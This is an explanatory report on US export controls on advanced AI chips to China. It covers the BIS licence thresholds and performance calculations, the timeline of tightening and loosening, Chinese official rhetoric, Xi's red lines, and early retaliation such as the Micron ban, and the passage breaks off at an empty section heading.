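# Does China regard US chip restrictions as a major provocation, and what does this mean for AI diplomacy?

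## What are the US chip restrictions, and what would make them a major provocation?

The US chip restrictions are export controls that limit China's access to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and to the machines that make them. The Biden administration introduced them on 7 October 2022, and the Biden and Trump administrations have since revised them several times, mostly to tighten them but occasionally to relax them. The restrictions matter to AI because companies train and run large models on thousands of these chips at once, and American designers, above all Nvidia, supply the best ones. Beijing objects to the restrictions, but it is harder to establish how strongly it objects and whether its objection affects talks between the two governments about the risks of AI. The answer depends partly on what counts as a major provocation.

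### Who writes the controls, and how a licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

Most of the controls are licence requirements rather than flat bans. An exporter has to ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for permission before shipping, and BIS publishes in advance how it is likely to decide. Under a presumption of approval the exporter usually gets the licence, under a presumption of denial it usually doesn't, and case-by-case review carries no presumption either way. A licence requirement can therefore be close to paperwork or close to an embargo. The main text on chips, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), sets a presumption of denial for advanced AI chips bound for China, which is why people loosely call the controls a ban.

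The controls also cover goods that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over many items that foreign factories make with US technology, including the AI chips that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes. Since October 2023, the licence requirement has also covered controlled chips sold to subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China, wherever those subsidiaries are located, as BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* explains.

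### The four kinds of control

The best-known restrictions are based on chip performance. BIS scores each chip using its published specifications, and a chip that scores above a set threshold needs a licence. In December 2024, BIS extended the restrictions to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024).

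Controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to stop China from making the chips it can no longer buy. *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), states that the aim is to "further impair" that capability. The most important equipment is the lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon, and the Dutch company ASML dominates its manufacture. *All In*, a note by the research firm Rhodium Group on the October 2023 rules, explains that Chinese factories can make fairly advanced chips on older lithography machines by printing each layer in several passes, but that this causes more errors. The errors hurt AI chips most because those chips are large. Suppose that 20 random defects land on a silicon wafer and each ruins a different chip. A wafer that holds 600 small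 phone processors still yields 580 good ones, or 97%. A wafer that holds 66 chips the size of Nvidia's A100, an AI processor, yields 46, or 70%. By restricting even the older machines, BIS makes this method slower and more expensive, though still possible.

BIS also restricts companies by name, through its Entity List. Anyone who wants to sell US goods to a listed company needs a licence. In October 2023 BIS added two Chinese designers of AI chips, Biren and Moore Threads, and their subsidiaries, and required foundries (factories that make chips to other firms' designs) to get a licence before producing anything for them. The December 2024 package added 140 more names. In an essay for the Asia Society, Paul Triolo, a technology consultant and critic of the controls, counts more than a thousand Chinese firms added since 2022 (Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*).

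The newest controls concern remote access, which means renting computing time on chips in somebody else's data centre. For years the rules did not cover this. BIS had told companies that a provider of computing capacity exports nothing because it ships nothing to its customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore rent time abroad on chips they could not import. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of AI chips, well out of proportion to the size of their economies. In November 2026, BIS moved to restrict the practice by requiring a licence for chips in data centres that give Chinese companies access to computing power above a set total.

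### How BIS measures a chip

The score that decides whether a chip needs a licence is its total processing performance (TPP). The 2023 rule defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps that the chip can perform per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because each step contains two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Data sheets normally count both already, so in practice one takes the advertised trillions of operations per second and multiplies by the number of bits in each number. Where a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

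A chip's advertised speed can be double the figure BIS counts, because chipmakers often quote speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips over zeros. BIS counts only the speed without it.

The H100, the Nvidia chip that much of the industry used for training from 2023, has more than three times the threshold TPP of 4,800. Nvidia's data sheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second with sparsity for the most powerful version. Without sparsity the rate is half that, about 989.5 trillion, and multiplying 989.5 by 16 bits gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar figure from TechCrunch, which calculated for the 2026 remote-access rule that 12 million TPP is about 750 H100s, or 16,000 each.

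Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rules. The trade press reported its speed as 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second without sparsity. Multiplying 148 by 16 gives 2,368, a little under half the threshold.

The 2023 rule also restricts some chips with a low TPP, based on their performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimetres. Without this second test, a company could cut a restricted chip in half and sell the customer two. The A100, for example, has a TPP of about 4,990 and an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is 6.04. Half an A100 would have a TPP of about 2,500, below the 4,800 threshold, but its density would still be 6.04 because its area would also halve. BIS set the density threshold at 5.92 for data-centre chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more, which is just low enough to cover the half-sized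 chip.

The H20 reportedly has about the same silicon area as the H100, 814 square millimetres. With a TPP of 2,368, that would give it a density of 2.9, well short of 5.92. It also falls outside a lower tier of chips, for which an exporter must at least notify BIS. That tier begins at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The H20 is 32 points below the first TPP threshold and 0.3 below the second density threshold, so Nvidia evidently designed it to fall just outside the rule.

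Neither test measures memory, and the H20 has plenty of it. *Back to the Future*, a July 2025 Rhodium Group note, describes the chip as poor for training large models but very good for inference, which means running a trained model. Inference was becoming a larger share of AI work. This gap in the tests explains why Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025 even though the chip complied with every published threshold.

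### Tightening and loosening

That restriction lasted about three months. The US government imposed it in letters to Nvidia on 9 April 2025, and by 14 July Nvidia had announced that the White House had promised it licences. In December 2025 Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has the same raw computing power as the H100 and more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law, moving chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

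On paper this is a large concession, since it allows for chips at more than three times the 2023 threshold, but the conditions are heavy. An exporter may sell China no more than half of what it has sold in the United States, must serve American customers first, and must have an independent US laboratory test the chips before they ship. According to Triolo, BIS had not approved any exports under these conditions by late February 2026.

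The US also reversed the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden rule of January 2025 that would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere in the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025), but formally repealed it only in November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The table also draws on the original 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*.

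| Date | Step | Direction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips, supercomputer items and chipmaking equipment going to China | Tighter | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| October 2023 | Density test added; more equipment covered; Biren and Moore Threads listed | Tighter | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory covered; 140 entities listed | Tighter | Holland & Knight |
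| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule creates worldwide licensing | Tighter | Mondaq |
| April 2025 | Letters restrict the H20 | Tighter | Rhodium Group |
| May 2025 | BIS drops enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule, but warns against using Huawei's AI chips | Mixed | Mondaq |
| July 2025 | White House promises licences for the H20 | Looser | Rhodium Group |
| September 2025 | Affiliates Rule extends listings to majority-owned subsidiaries; suspended that November | Tighter, then looser | Triolo |
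| December 2025 | Trump agrees to H200 sales; BIS rule follows on 15 January 2026 | Looser | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| November 2026 | Licences for large-scale remote access | Tighter | National Law Review |

The US has loosened only restrictions that concern finished chips, remote licensing schemes or company lists. It has kept the core controls on chipmaking equipment in place throughout. Rhodium Group argued in 2025 that these controls would logically stay, because an administration that wants China to buy Nvidia's chips has no reason to help Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, make better ones.

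### What Washington says the controls are for

Nearly every official text on the restrictions puts military use first. According to the 2023 rule, AI models trained on advanced chips could improve combat drones, target recognition, hypersonic missile guidance and cyberattacks. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, promised a "clear focus on military applications" when she announced the rule.

A second, broader aim is to keep a technological lead over China, which is harder to reconcile with the first. Triolo traces it to speeches in autumn 2022 by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, who wanted the lead to be as large as possible and no longer just a generation or two. The January 2026 rule, which loosened the controls, still refers to maintaining American "technological superiority". Triolo also reports that Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, rejects this reading and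 says the controls were never designed to preserve US dominance. But this reading matters most for Beijing's reaction, because a country can more easily tolerate a rival that withholds weapons technology than one that wants to keep it behind in general.

US officials also claim that the controls are narrow. Sullivan described them as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning that they cover few technologies but guard them strictly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls its approach "calibrated" and says it tried not to interfere unduly with commercial trade. The claim has some merit for chips, since BIS exempted most consumer chips and left many ordinary semiconductors alone. It is weaker for equipment. BIS drew the line for "advanced" logic chips at the 16/14-nanometre generation, although Triolo points out that the leading manufacturers had already moved on to 7 and 5. The October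 2023 rules also covered an ASML machine two generations older than the oldest one the Dutch government had restricted.

Trump's officials have added a different justification. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the point of selling the H20 was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack", so that Huawei would lose customers. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the H200 decision similarly, saying the sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security (2026)). Some controls also now look like leverage for negotiations. Officials claimed in July 2025 that the H20 restriction had been a bargaining chip all along, although Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had told the Senate weeks earlier that the US would not trade chips for rare earths. Rhodium Group separates "foundational" controls, which are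 meant to hold back China's chip and AI industry, from "transactional" ones, which Washington imposes to have something to give back. Equipment controls are foundational, and the limits on chip-design software that Washington imposed and withdrew in 2025 were transactional, but the H20 restriction is hard to place in either group.

### Four tests for a major provocation

Governments protest a great deal, and Beijing protests many US acts about which it then does nothing. To separate the serious cases from the routine ones, it helps to fix some tests before looking at the record on chips:

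1. China's leader protests in person. An objection from Xi Jinping to the US president counts for more than one from a ministry spokesman, who answers questions about some American measure most working days.
2. China answers at real cost to itself. A countermeasure that hurts Chinese exporters or frightens off foreign investors is evidence of resolve. One that mainly helps Chinese chipmakers win orders at home isn't, since Beijing might have wanted it anyway.
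3. China suspends talks on unrelated matters. This is the test that bears most directly on AI diplomacy.
4. The damage outlasts a US concession. If Washington relaxes the measure and relations promptly recover, Beijing was probably negotiating. If they don't, something else is going on.

The restrictions must pass at least one of the first three tests to count as "major", and passing several makes the case much stronger. The fourth test mainly distinguishes a provocation from a bargaining demand, meaning something Beijing wants and would make concessions to get. A government that is bargaining may threaten loudly and even accept losses for a while, but it has good reason to stop once it gets what it asked for. Beijing's behavior after Washington loosened the restrictions in July and December 2025 is therefore useful evidence.

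A standing grievance is a complaint that Beijing raises at meeting after meeting, perhaps sincerely, while it carries on with everything else. It fails all of the first three tests, or passes only the first because the leader also routinely repeats it.

The tests have weaknesses. The public learns about leaders' conversations mostly from readouts, the summaries that each government publishes, and each government chooses what to include. A bigger problem is working out which US action China is responding to. In April 2025 the United States restricted the H20 chip on the same day it raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125%, so nobody can say with confidence which of the two a given Chinese response was meant to answer. And when Washington treats a control as something to trade away in negotiations, it encourages China to bargain in return, which outsiders can mistake for anger.

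### Taiwan as a yardstick

Beijing claims Taiwan as its own territory and calls it the first red line in relations with the United States. Two episodes over Taiwan show how the tests apply when China does treat an American act as a provocation.

On 2 August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, landed in Taipei. Xi had warned Biden about Taiwan in a call on 28 July, saying that those who play with fire will perish by it. After she landed, China's military held several days of live-fire exercises around the island. On 5 August the foreign ministry cancelled three sets of military talks with the United States and suspended cooperation in five fields unrelated to Taiwan: climate change, drugs, cross-border crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants. The visit therefore passes the first and third tests easily. The second is less clear. China took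 on some military risk by closing channels that exist to prevent accidents, and it alarmed its neighbours, but the halt to cooperation on drugs hurt Washington more than Beijing. The fourth test cannot be applied because Washington made no concession, so one can only measure how long the damage lasted. Climate talks resumed after Xi and Biden met in Bali that November, but the military channels were not restored until their next summit, in November 2023, about fifteen months after the visit.

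The second episode was much smaller. On 17 July 2024 the foreign ministry announced that China had suspended consultations with the United States on arms control and non-proliferation, citing continued US arms sales to Taiwan. Those sales had gone on for decades and were a clear example of a standing grievance, and Xi made no special protest over them that month. China gave up little by suspending the consultations, which had been held only once, in November 2023, and which Washington had wanted much more than Beijing had. The case therefore passes only the third test.

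July 2024 is thus roughly at the bottom of the scale, and August 2022 is much higher. The July 2024 case also suggests refining the third test by asking how much Beijing valued the talks it broke off. China can most easily close a channel that it entered mainly because the Americans asked, and an old grievance can be reason enough to do so.

The first chip controls are hard to judge by this standard because of their timing. BIS published them on 7 October 2022, nine weeks after the foreign ministry's announcement on Pelosi. By then, Beijing had already suspended most of the talks it might have suspended in protest.

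## How has Beijing described the restrictions?

Chinese officials condemned the chip restrictions the day after BIS published them in October 2022, and they kept objecting as Washington tightened them. Spokespersons for the foreign ministry and the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which handles disputes over export controls, comment on particular US measures, usually in response to journalists' questions. Ministers raise the subject with foreign visitors and counterparts, and Xi Jinping raises it with the US president, which is the subject of the first of the four tests. The language mostly got harsher between 2022 and mid-2025. It was more uneven in 2026, when MOFCOM used some of its mildest wording on chips in June and some of its angriest on AI in July.

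### The first protests

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reacted first, at a regular press conference on 8 October 2022. The question about chips was the seventh of eleven in the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 8, 2022* (2022), and Mao answered it in five sentences. She accused the US of abusing export controls to keep its "sci-tech hegemony" and predicted that it would fail to hold back China's development and only isolate itself.

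MOFCOM followed with a statement on 10 October, as Liu (2022) reported in *China harshly rebukes US' chip export controls*. The ministry first welcomed BIS's recent removal of nine Chinese entities from its Unverified List, which names companies whose use of US goods BIS has been unable to check. MOFCOM said this proved that the two sides could solve problems together. It then called the new controls an act of technological hegemony, said that China strongly opposed them and told the US to stop, but did not threaten any action.

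Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, carried the same statement in a different translation, with "bullying" instead of "hegemony" and "resolute opposition" instead of strong opposition. Ranking Beijing's statements by their English wording is therefore risky, because the differences may come from the translation.

Beijing's response changed a year later. After BIS tightened the rules in October 2023, MOFCOM said that it "strongly deplores and firmly opposes" the move and promised to take necessary measures to protect China's interests, according to Global Times' *China hits back at intensified US chip export controls*. In 2024 the ministry objected before the new rules were published. *MOFCOM Regular Press Conference (November 28, 2024)* (2024) records a reporter asking about rumours that Washington would list as many as 200 Chinese chip companies, and the spokesman answering that China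 firmly opposed such steps. When BIS published the rules on 2 December, MOFCOM accused the US of "economic coercion" the same day and again promised necessary measures, as reported in Global Times' *US talks one way and acts another* (2024). According to WorldECR (2024), a trade journal on export controls, the foreign ministry said on 3 December that it had lodged "serious protests" with Washington. This time MOFCOM also announced a countermeasure, on the same day.

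### The dispute over Huawei's Ascend chips

Earlier restrictions had limited what China could buy or make, but in May 2025 BIS also tried to limit what it could sell. BIS announced that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. It reasoned that Huawei had probably relied on US technology to design and produce the chips without the licences it needed. If so, the chips were the product of a violation, and a US rule called General Prohibition 10 forbids knowingly dealing in such goods.

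Beijing's response began mildly and hardened over about a week. In the first comment from the commerce ministry (MOFCOM), spokeswoman He Yongqian called the US move "not conducive" to long-term cooperation and asked Washington to correct it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Blasts New U.S. Rule Banning Use of Huawei's Ascend*. On 16 May the foreign ministry demanded an end to the "unscrupulous suppression" of Chinese technology companies, in the words of Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop suppression of Chinese tech enterprises, AI industry* (2025).

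BIS then rewrote its announcement. It dropped the claim about use anywhere in the world and said it was only alerting industry to the risks of Chinese AI chips, as Fortune (2025) reported. MOFCOM wasn't satisfied. It invoked the tariff truce the two governments had just reached in Geneva and said China would take "resolute measures" if the US went on causing it substantive harm, according to Li (2025). On 20 May Wang Yi, the foreign minister, told the visiting president of the Asia Society that the attempt to ban Chinese chips was "blatant unilateral bullying", and the next day MOFCOM made its most specific threat so far.

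Beijing became angrier after Washington softened its wording, probably because BIS had softened little else. Companies that used the chips still had to worry about breaking US law and facing BIS enforcement, which was enough to put off foreign buyers.

MOFCOM aimed its threat of 21 May at those companies. It warned that anyone who implemented the US measures, or helped to, might be breaking China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and would bear legal responsibility. SMM's *US Attempts to Ban China's Advanced Computing Chips Globally* (2025) carries the full text in English. Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War* explains how China could enforce this. Article 12 of the 2021 law forbids organisations and individuals to carry out another country's discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens or companies, and lets the victims sue for compensation in Chinese courts.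 Under regulations from March 2025, officials can also summon offenders for interviews and order them to change their conduct.

A company could thus break US law by using an Ascend chip and Chinese law by refusing one. Geopolitechs points out that it would be hard to tell whether a refusal was illegal, since a Chinese firm that stops buying Ascend chips may be afraid of BIS or may have a delayed project. It is also unclear whether writing a compliance clause into a supply contract, or merely assessing the legal risk, counts as assisting the US. Companies can apply for a waiver under the EU's comparable law against foreign sanctions, but the Chinese law has no such procedure.

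Officials had rarely used Article 12, though vague rules of this kind can frighten companies even when they are rarely used. As of May 2025, Geopolitechs knew of only one public case. A Chinese company had built a floating oil storage and water treatment module for a European client. The US Treasury then sanctioned the builder, and the client withheld nearly 100 million yuan. The builder sued in China and got its money, but only after the client had obtained a US licence to pay, so nobody had to violate US sanctions.

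### The statements of 2026

MOFCOM sounded more cautious in April 2026, when the US House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the MATCH Act, a bill on controls for chipmaking hardware. Supporters said it would close loopholes through which the Chinese military could get advanced chips. Global Times reported that the ministry said on 25 April the bill would severely disrupt the global chip industry if it became law. The ministry promised to follow the bill, "carefully assess its impact" and take necessary measures.

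In June a reporter asked He Yongqian about further steps by the US Commerce Department to close "regulatory loopholes" on chips. According to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026), she repeated the usual complaints, said that "China has always opposed this" and urged the US to correct its practices and stop discriminating against China. She didn't threaten retaliation.

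| Date | US measure | How MOFCOM described it | What it threatened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Technological hegemony; "strongly opposes" | Nothing | Liu |
| October 2023 | Tighter chip and equipment rules | Unilateral bullying; "strongly deplores and firmly opposes" | Necessary measures | Global Times |
| December 2024 | Controls on memory and equipment; many more companies listed | Economic coercion and interference in trade with third countries; "firmly opposes" | Necessary measures | Global Times |
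| May 2025 | Guidance against using Huawei's Ascend chips | Unilateral bullying and a breach of international law | Legal liability for anyone who complies; resolute measures | SMM |
| April 2026 | MATCH Act passes in committee | Abuse of export controls; "consistently opposed" | Necessary measures, after assessing the impact | Global Times |
| June 2026 | Closing of chip "loopholes" | Abuse of export controls; "always opposed" | Nothing | Xinhua |

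The US measures in the table vary widely in size, so Beijing's milder statements may only reflect smaller measures. A committee vote does not yet restrict anyone, and an answer at a weekly briefing usually carries less weight than a written statement. But Beijing may also have held back on purpose to preserve the trade truce the two governments agreed on in October 2025, since it might have had to carry out any threats it made.

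Chinese officials were not always restrained. In July 2026, US officials threatened sanctions on Chinese AI companies for distillation (training a model on the outputs of another company's model). China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) called this "a typical form of AI hegemonism" and promised "all necessary measures" against any action that caused China substantive harm. In the same statement, *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*, the ministry also asked Washington to strengthen dialogue on AI.

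### How strong is "firmly opposes"?

Chinese ministries word their protests using a set of fixed phrases, and observers try to read the choice of phrase as a signal. The phrases fall on two scales, one for disapproval and one for threats.

China's mildest expression of disapproval is to say it has "taken note" of something. The Ministry of Commerce began this way in August 2025, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security removed the China plants of Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix from a list of factories with standing permission to receive US goods. The ministry went on to blame American selfishness in the same statement, *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Revocation of Validated End-User Authorization*. The stronger wordings, in increasing order, are that China opposes an act, as in June 2026, that it firmly opposes it, and that it "strongly deplores and firmly opposes" it. When the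 foreign ministry says it has lodged serious protests, Chinese diplomats have also complained directly to the US government.

The mildest statements from China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) mention no consequences. Stronger ones promise to do what is necessary, then to take "necessary measures", then to take "all necessary" or "resolute" ones. The strongest announce a countermeasure. MOFCOM sometimes makes a threat conditional, as in May 2025 and July 2026, when it referred to substantive harm. When it announces a countermeasure, it tends to cite earlier protests that Washington ignored, which can help justify the retaliation. In 2026, when it retaliated against the US telecommunications regulator, it said the regulator had acted "in disregard of China's strong opposition" (*MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on Countermeasures Against the U.S. Federal Communications Commission*).

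The disapproval scale isn't a very good guide to how much Beijing cares, because MOFCOM also "strongly deplores and firmly opposes" much smaller things. For example, it used the phrase in July 2026 when the US Department of War put some Chinese research institutions on a sanctions list (*MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Department of War*, from China's Ministry of Commerce). The threat scale is a little more informative, but "necessary measures" still commits Beijing to nothing, because Beijing decides what is necessary.

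### What Xi told Biden

Xi and Biden spoke four times between the first chip controls and the end of Biden's term. Xi objected to US technology policy each time, and his objections became more pointed.

Xi and Biden first met as presidents in Bali on 14 November 2022, a little over five weeks after BIS published the controls. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Bali* (2022), Xi says that starting a "technology war" serves nobody's interests and that containment will only strengthen the will of the Chinese people, but he doesn't mention chips or export controls. Fortune (2022) connected the remark to the chip controls, which were probably its most direct cause. But Xi calls only Taiwan a red line in the readout.

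A year later, in Woodside, near San Francisco, Xi himself named export controls. He told Biden that they seriously hurt China's interests and that stifling Chinese technology deprived the Chinese people of "their right to development". He also asked the US to take tangible steps to lift its sanctions (*President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs).

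Xi made the first threat in a phone call with Biden on 2 April 2024, saying that China was "not going to sit back and watch" if the US insisted on holding down its high technology. In the Chinese and English readouts published by the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office (2024), this warning appears in the same paragraph as Xi's remarks on Taiwan, which use a very similar expression. Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, took the arrangement as a sign that technology restrictions probably worry Xi more than anything except Taiwan. Biden answered that the US would keep taking "necessary actions" to stop others from using its technology against it, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

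When Xi met Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024, he listed four red lines that the US must not challenge: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and "China's development right" (*President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). This was his strongest language to Biden on the subject, because it put a dispute about development in the same category as a possible war over Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, read the list as an attempt to set terms for President-elect Donald Trump.

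Sources disagree about how old the list is. *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a briefing from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, claims that Xi had already set out all four red lines in Bali. The Bali readout doesn't support this, although Xi did cover the same four subjects there in the same order. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that foreign minister Wang Yi had used the formula with Antony Blinken, Biden's secretary of state, before Lima, and thinks Xi was using it with a president for the first time. If that is right, Beijing turned its 2022 complaints into red lines two years later.

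A red line normally warns an opponent against something it hasn't done yet, but Xi's fourth red line looks more like a way of ranking an existing grievance. He didn't say what would cross it. If the chip restrictions do, the US had crossed it two years before he drew it, and BIS published its next big package of restrictions only 16 days afterward.

Xi also kept export controls separate from AI cooperation. At the Woodside meeting, he both complained about the controls and agreed to government talks on AI. In Lima, he and Biden affirmed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

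By the first test, the restrictions count as a major provocation, because Xi protested to the US president in person and made his complaint more specific over time. Taiwan passes the test more clearly, since Xi calls it the first red line and gives it far more space in the readouts. The complaint about the restrictions comes up at every meeting, but a standing grievance would too.

### The reasons Beijing gives

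Officials at all three levels describe the restrictions as containment, a deliberate effort to keep China weak. Biden denied this in Bali and again at Woodside, where he said the US did not want to suppress China's development. Chinese officials reply that American officials say one thing and do another. BIS has made that reply easier by writing openly about impairing Chinese chipmaking and maintaining American technological superiority. The containment charge is still too broad, because a government that wanted to stop China's growth in general would have cut off ordinary chips as well.

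The second reason is the right to development. At Woodside, Xi argued that China's growth now depends on innovation, so blocking its technology also blocks its growth and harms ordinary people. This turns a dispute about a few thousand kinds of product into one about living standards, which matter a great deal to the Communist Party's claim to rule. The argument is weak because China's right to develop its own AI chips doesn't oblige anyone to sell it Nvidia's.

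That objection has less force against Beijing's third complaint, that Washington stops others from trading with China. Beijing calls this long-arm jurisdiction, meaning that the US applies its own law to foreigners abroad. In December 2024 MOFCOM complained that the new rules interfered in trade between China and third countries. It made the same charge in October 2025, when BIS put more companies on the Entity List (*MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Adding Multiple Chinese Entities*, from China's Ministry of Commerce). The Ascend guidance gave Beijing its best case, because the US was discouraging, say, a Malaysian company from using a Chinese product. MOFCOM could claim to be defending other countries' right to develop AI as well as China's. It also had a practical reason to do so, since those countries are Huawei's potential customers.

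Alongside these complaints, Chinese officials claim that the restrictions don't work. Mao Ning said so on the first day, and Xi told Biden at Woodside that no outside force would stop China's growth. By July 2026 MOFCOM was boasting that Chinese AI models were very close behind American ones and led in certain capabilities. The restrictions can both do serious harm and fail to stop China, though the two claims seem to conflict, if they make progress more expensive without preventing it. The boast also helps the government at home, where it would look weak if it only complained.

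### Chinese companies and experts

Companies sounded much calmer than the ministries in October 2022. ACM Research, which makes chipmaking equipment, said the effect would be controllable. The surveillance company Dahua, on the Entity List since 2019, said it had long since adapted. Hygon, a chip designer, expected no major short-term impact but said it still had to assess the long-term impact, according to Global Times. Neither the companies nor MOFCOM are neutral judges of how serious the restrictions were, because listed companies want to reassure their shareholders and MOFCOM wants to show that Washington is doing damage.

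The experts quoted in the state press were closer to the government's position. In *US' new chip export curbs seen as tech hegemony*, Ma (2022) reported that officials and experts called the curbs part of a systematic push to contain China's technological rise. They put more emphasis than Xi did on the losses of American and other foreign chip companies, which had earned a lot of money in China.

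By December 2024 the industry no longer sounded calm in public. The day after the US issued new rules, four industry associations urged Chinese companies to reconsider buying American chips and equipment and to look for other suppliers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated the appeals in *Four Chinese Industry Associations Issue Statements Condemning U.S. Sanctions*, warns that the Communist Party controls all such associations and that the appeals should be read as the leadership's view. We therefore can't tell from them whether managers had changed their minds, but they do suggest that the leadership wanted others besides its own spokespersons to protest.

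### How far to trust the words

MOFCOM would probably protest whether China's leaders were furious or only mildly annoyed, because a ministry risks almost nothing by protesting. Xi risks somewhat more with his statements. If he tells the US president that China won't sit back and then does nothing, his later warnings will be less credible, including those on Taiwan. He can limit the damage by staying vague, as he mostly has on chips.

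A threat from Beijing is stronger evidence when it specifies whom Beijing will punish and under which law, because anyone can later check whether it followed through. Beijing specified both in the Ascend threat, and China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) has since shown that it is willing to use the law it cited, the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. In October 2025 it used the law to punish US-based companies linked to the South Korean shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean for assisting an American investigation into Chinese shipping, according to the ministry. *Sanctions 2026* (Xing 2026) describes a May 2026 order in which MOFCOM cited the same law to block US sanctions on five Chinese companies over Iranian oil. Neither case involved chips. A company that turns down Ascend chips for fear of BIS can infer from these cases that the legal risk in China is real, but not how large it is.

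MOFCOM has also taken action on chips themselves, with the countermeasure of December 2024 and again in 2025, when it opened an investigation into whether US measures on integrated circuits discriminate against China. But an investigation is an easy way to follow up a threat, and the ministry said any further steps would depend on "actual circumstances" (China's Ministry of Commerce).

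## When has Beijing retaliated against chip restrictions, and how hard?

Beijing did very little for almost six months after the first chip controls, then targeted one American company. Three years after those controls, it responded to a US export rule within ten days by claiming authority over goods that foreign factories make with Chinese rare earths. Its countermeasures became faster and harsher, but some of the harshest were responses to tariffs, not chip restrictions.

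### The WTO complaint and the Micron ban

China's first formal step was a complaint to the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 12 December 2022, 66 days after BIS published the controls. The complaint put little pressure on Washington. WTO rules let members restrict trade for security reasons, and since 2019 the organisation's appeals body had lacked enough judges to hear cases, so the US could have stalled an unfavourable ruling by appealing it.

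The first countermeasure with a commercial cost came on 31 March 2023, when China's internet regulator opened a security review of Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips. On 21 May it ruled that Micron had failed and barred operators of critical infrastructure, such as telecoms companies and banks, from buying its products. In *China's New Economic Weapons* (2025), Medeiros and Polk, who built a database of Chinese measures since 2018, call the review apparent retaliation for the chip controls. They also mention an older grudge against Micron, which had lobbied Washington to investigate a Chinese rival, Fujian Jinhua, that the US then cut off in 2018.

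Before Beijing ruled on Micron, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated that the company could lose $3.3 billion in annual sales if it were forced out of the Chinese memory market entirely, but the ban was narrower than that. CSIS's *China’s New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* also notes that excluding Micron would help South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix, so Beijing may have been offering South Korea a reason to stay out of the US controls. Tech Wire Asia (2023) called the ban China's most significant retaliation up to that point, yet "remarkably measured" compared with the long list of US restrictions.

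China's competition regulator has hurt US chip companies more quietly. In August 2023 Intel gave up buying Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli foundry, because the regulator had not ruled by the deadline. According to Medeiros and Polk, the deal was a perfect target for retaliation, and its failure set back Intel's plan to make chips for other companies. But the motive is hard to prove, because a regulator that doesn't decide never has to admit that it is retaliating. The regulator had also stopped Qualcomm from buying NXP for $44 billion in the same way in 2018, over four years before the chip controls.

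### From mineral licences to a ban

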